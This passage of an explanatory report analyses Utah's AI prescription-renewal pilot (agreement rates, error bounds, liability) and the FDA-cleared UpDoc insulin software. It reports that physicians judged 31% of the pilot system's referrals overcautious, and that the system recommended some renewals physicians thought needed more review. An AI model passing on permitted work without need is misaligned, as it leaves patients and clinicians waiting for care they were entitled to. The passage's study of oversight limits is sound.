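| Renewals spread evenly over ten classes | 25 | 12% |

Even in the best case, an error rate of 1.2% would mean 120 faulty renewals in every 10,000. If the physicians notice only half the errors, the bound doubles to 2.4%.

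According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the system recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months. Physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. The system passed the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who considered the referral appropriate in 69% of them and overcautious in 31%. The following figures apply these percentages to 1,000 requests.

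| Physician's view | AI recommended renewal | AI passed the case on |
|---|---|---|
| Suitable for renewal | 655 | 87 |
| Needs more information or a physician | 65 | 193 |

The headline agreement of 91% is therefore an incomplete measure. Physicians thought 258 of the 1,000 requests needed more than a simple renewal, and the system escalated 193 of these, or 75%. Without review, it would have renewed the other 65. Some of these renewals might have been harmless, since a doctor may ask for a test out of caution. But the physicians had seen the system's recommendation and may have agreed with it too readily.

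Because physicians questioned some renewals, the rule of three no longer applies. If they questioned 9% of 250 renewals in one class, the true rate would probably be between 6% and 13%. A state should therefore set a maximum error rate as well as a minimum number of reviews before it lets the system act alone. Otherwise a system could reach the next phase by completing enough cases, whatever its error rate.

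The physicians also judged each renewal on the information the AI had collected. If the system did not ask about a new symptom, they might have had no way to know about it. Utah considered making the pilot conditional on access to the health record kept by the patient's usual in-person provider (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). Reviewers could then compare the patient's answers with a separate source, although that record could be out of date.

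Responsibility for mistakes is unclear. Becker's reports that Doctronic's malpractice insurance holds the AI to the same standard as a physician, which resembles what Abràmoff and colleagues propose. But Michelle Mello, a Stanford health policy researcher cited by TechTarget, finds the contract unclear about the company's accountability if the system's errors injure patients, and insurance is of limited use to those patients if nobody can establish who is liable.

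### UpDoc and the language model that does not set the dose

UpDoc is software that helps adults already diagnosed with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. A clinician approves the dosing rules in advance instead of approving each dose.

According to McGuireWoods, the company describes UpDoc as the first cleared medical software to use language models that talk to patients. The FDA's clearance summary (2025) describes a much narrower system than one in which a language model decides how much insulin a patient takes. The clinician chooses the type of insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the method of adjustment. Patients report their glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses by typing, chatting or speaking. The software then calculates the next dose from the clinician's settings.

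The summary mentions a conversational "UpDoc Agent" but does not name a language model. Innolitics' *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026) infers that a language model turns the conversation into structured data, which a separate program uses to calculate the dose. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* supports the second half of that account. It requires the insulin calculation to remain deterministic after any preapproved update, so the same inputs must always produce the same dose. If UpDoc uses a language model, the model collects information and communicates instructions but does not choose the dose.

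A spokesperson for the US health department told MedTech Dive that the FDA had not yet authorised any device enabled by generative AI, which seems to conflict with the company's announcement. The company and the government may be classifying the product differently, or the company may have announced features that the clearance does not cover. Either way, the clearance is not evidence that the FDA has accepted a language model making treatment decisions.

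Other limits reduce the need to check each dose. An adjustment cannot exceed 20% unless the clinician specifies otherwise. The software does not interpret symptoms. If a patient reports one that the treatment plan does not cover, the software locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose reductions trigger a review by the clinician. UpDoc submitted software, security and usability tests but no clinical trial, relying on the product's similarity to an insulin calculator that the FDA had already cleared.

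The remaining risk is that the software records the wrong information. If a patient reports a glucose reading of 118 and the software records 180, a correct formula could still recommend too much insulin. Similarly, a diagnostic system could use a language model to interview the patient and a fixed formula to calculate the probability of embolism. Clinicians could check the formula once and use it for thousands of patients. But if the model wrongly recorded that the 58-year-old had not travelled, the formula would give the wrong probability, so someone would still have to confirm the recorded answers with each patient.
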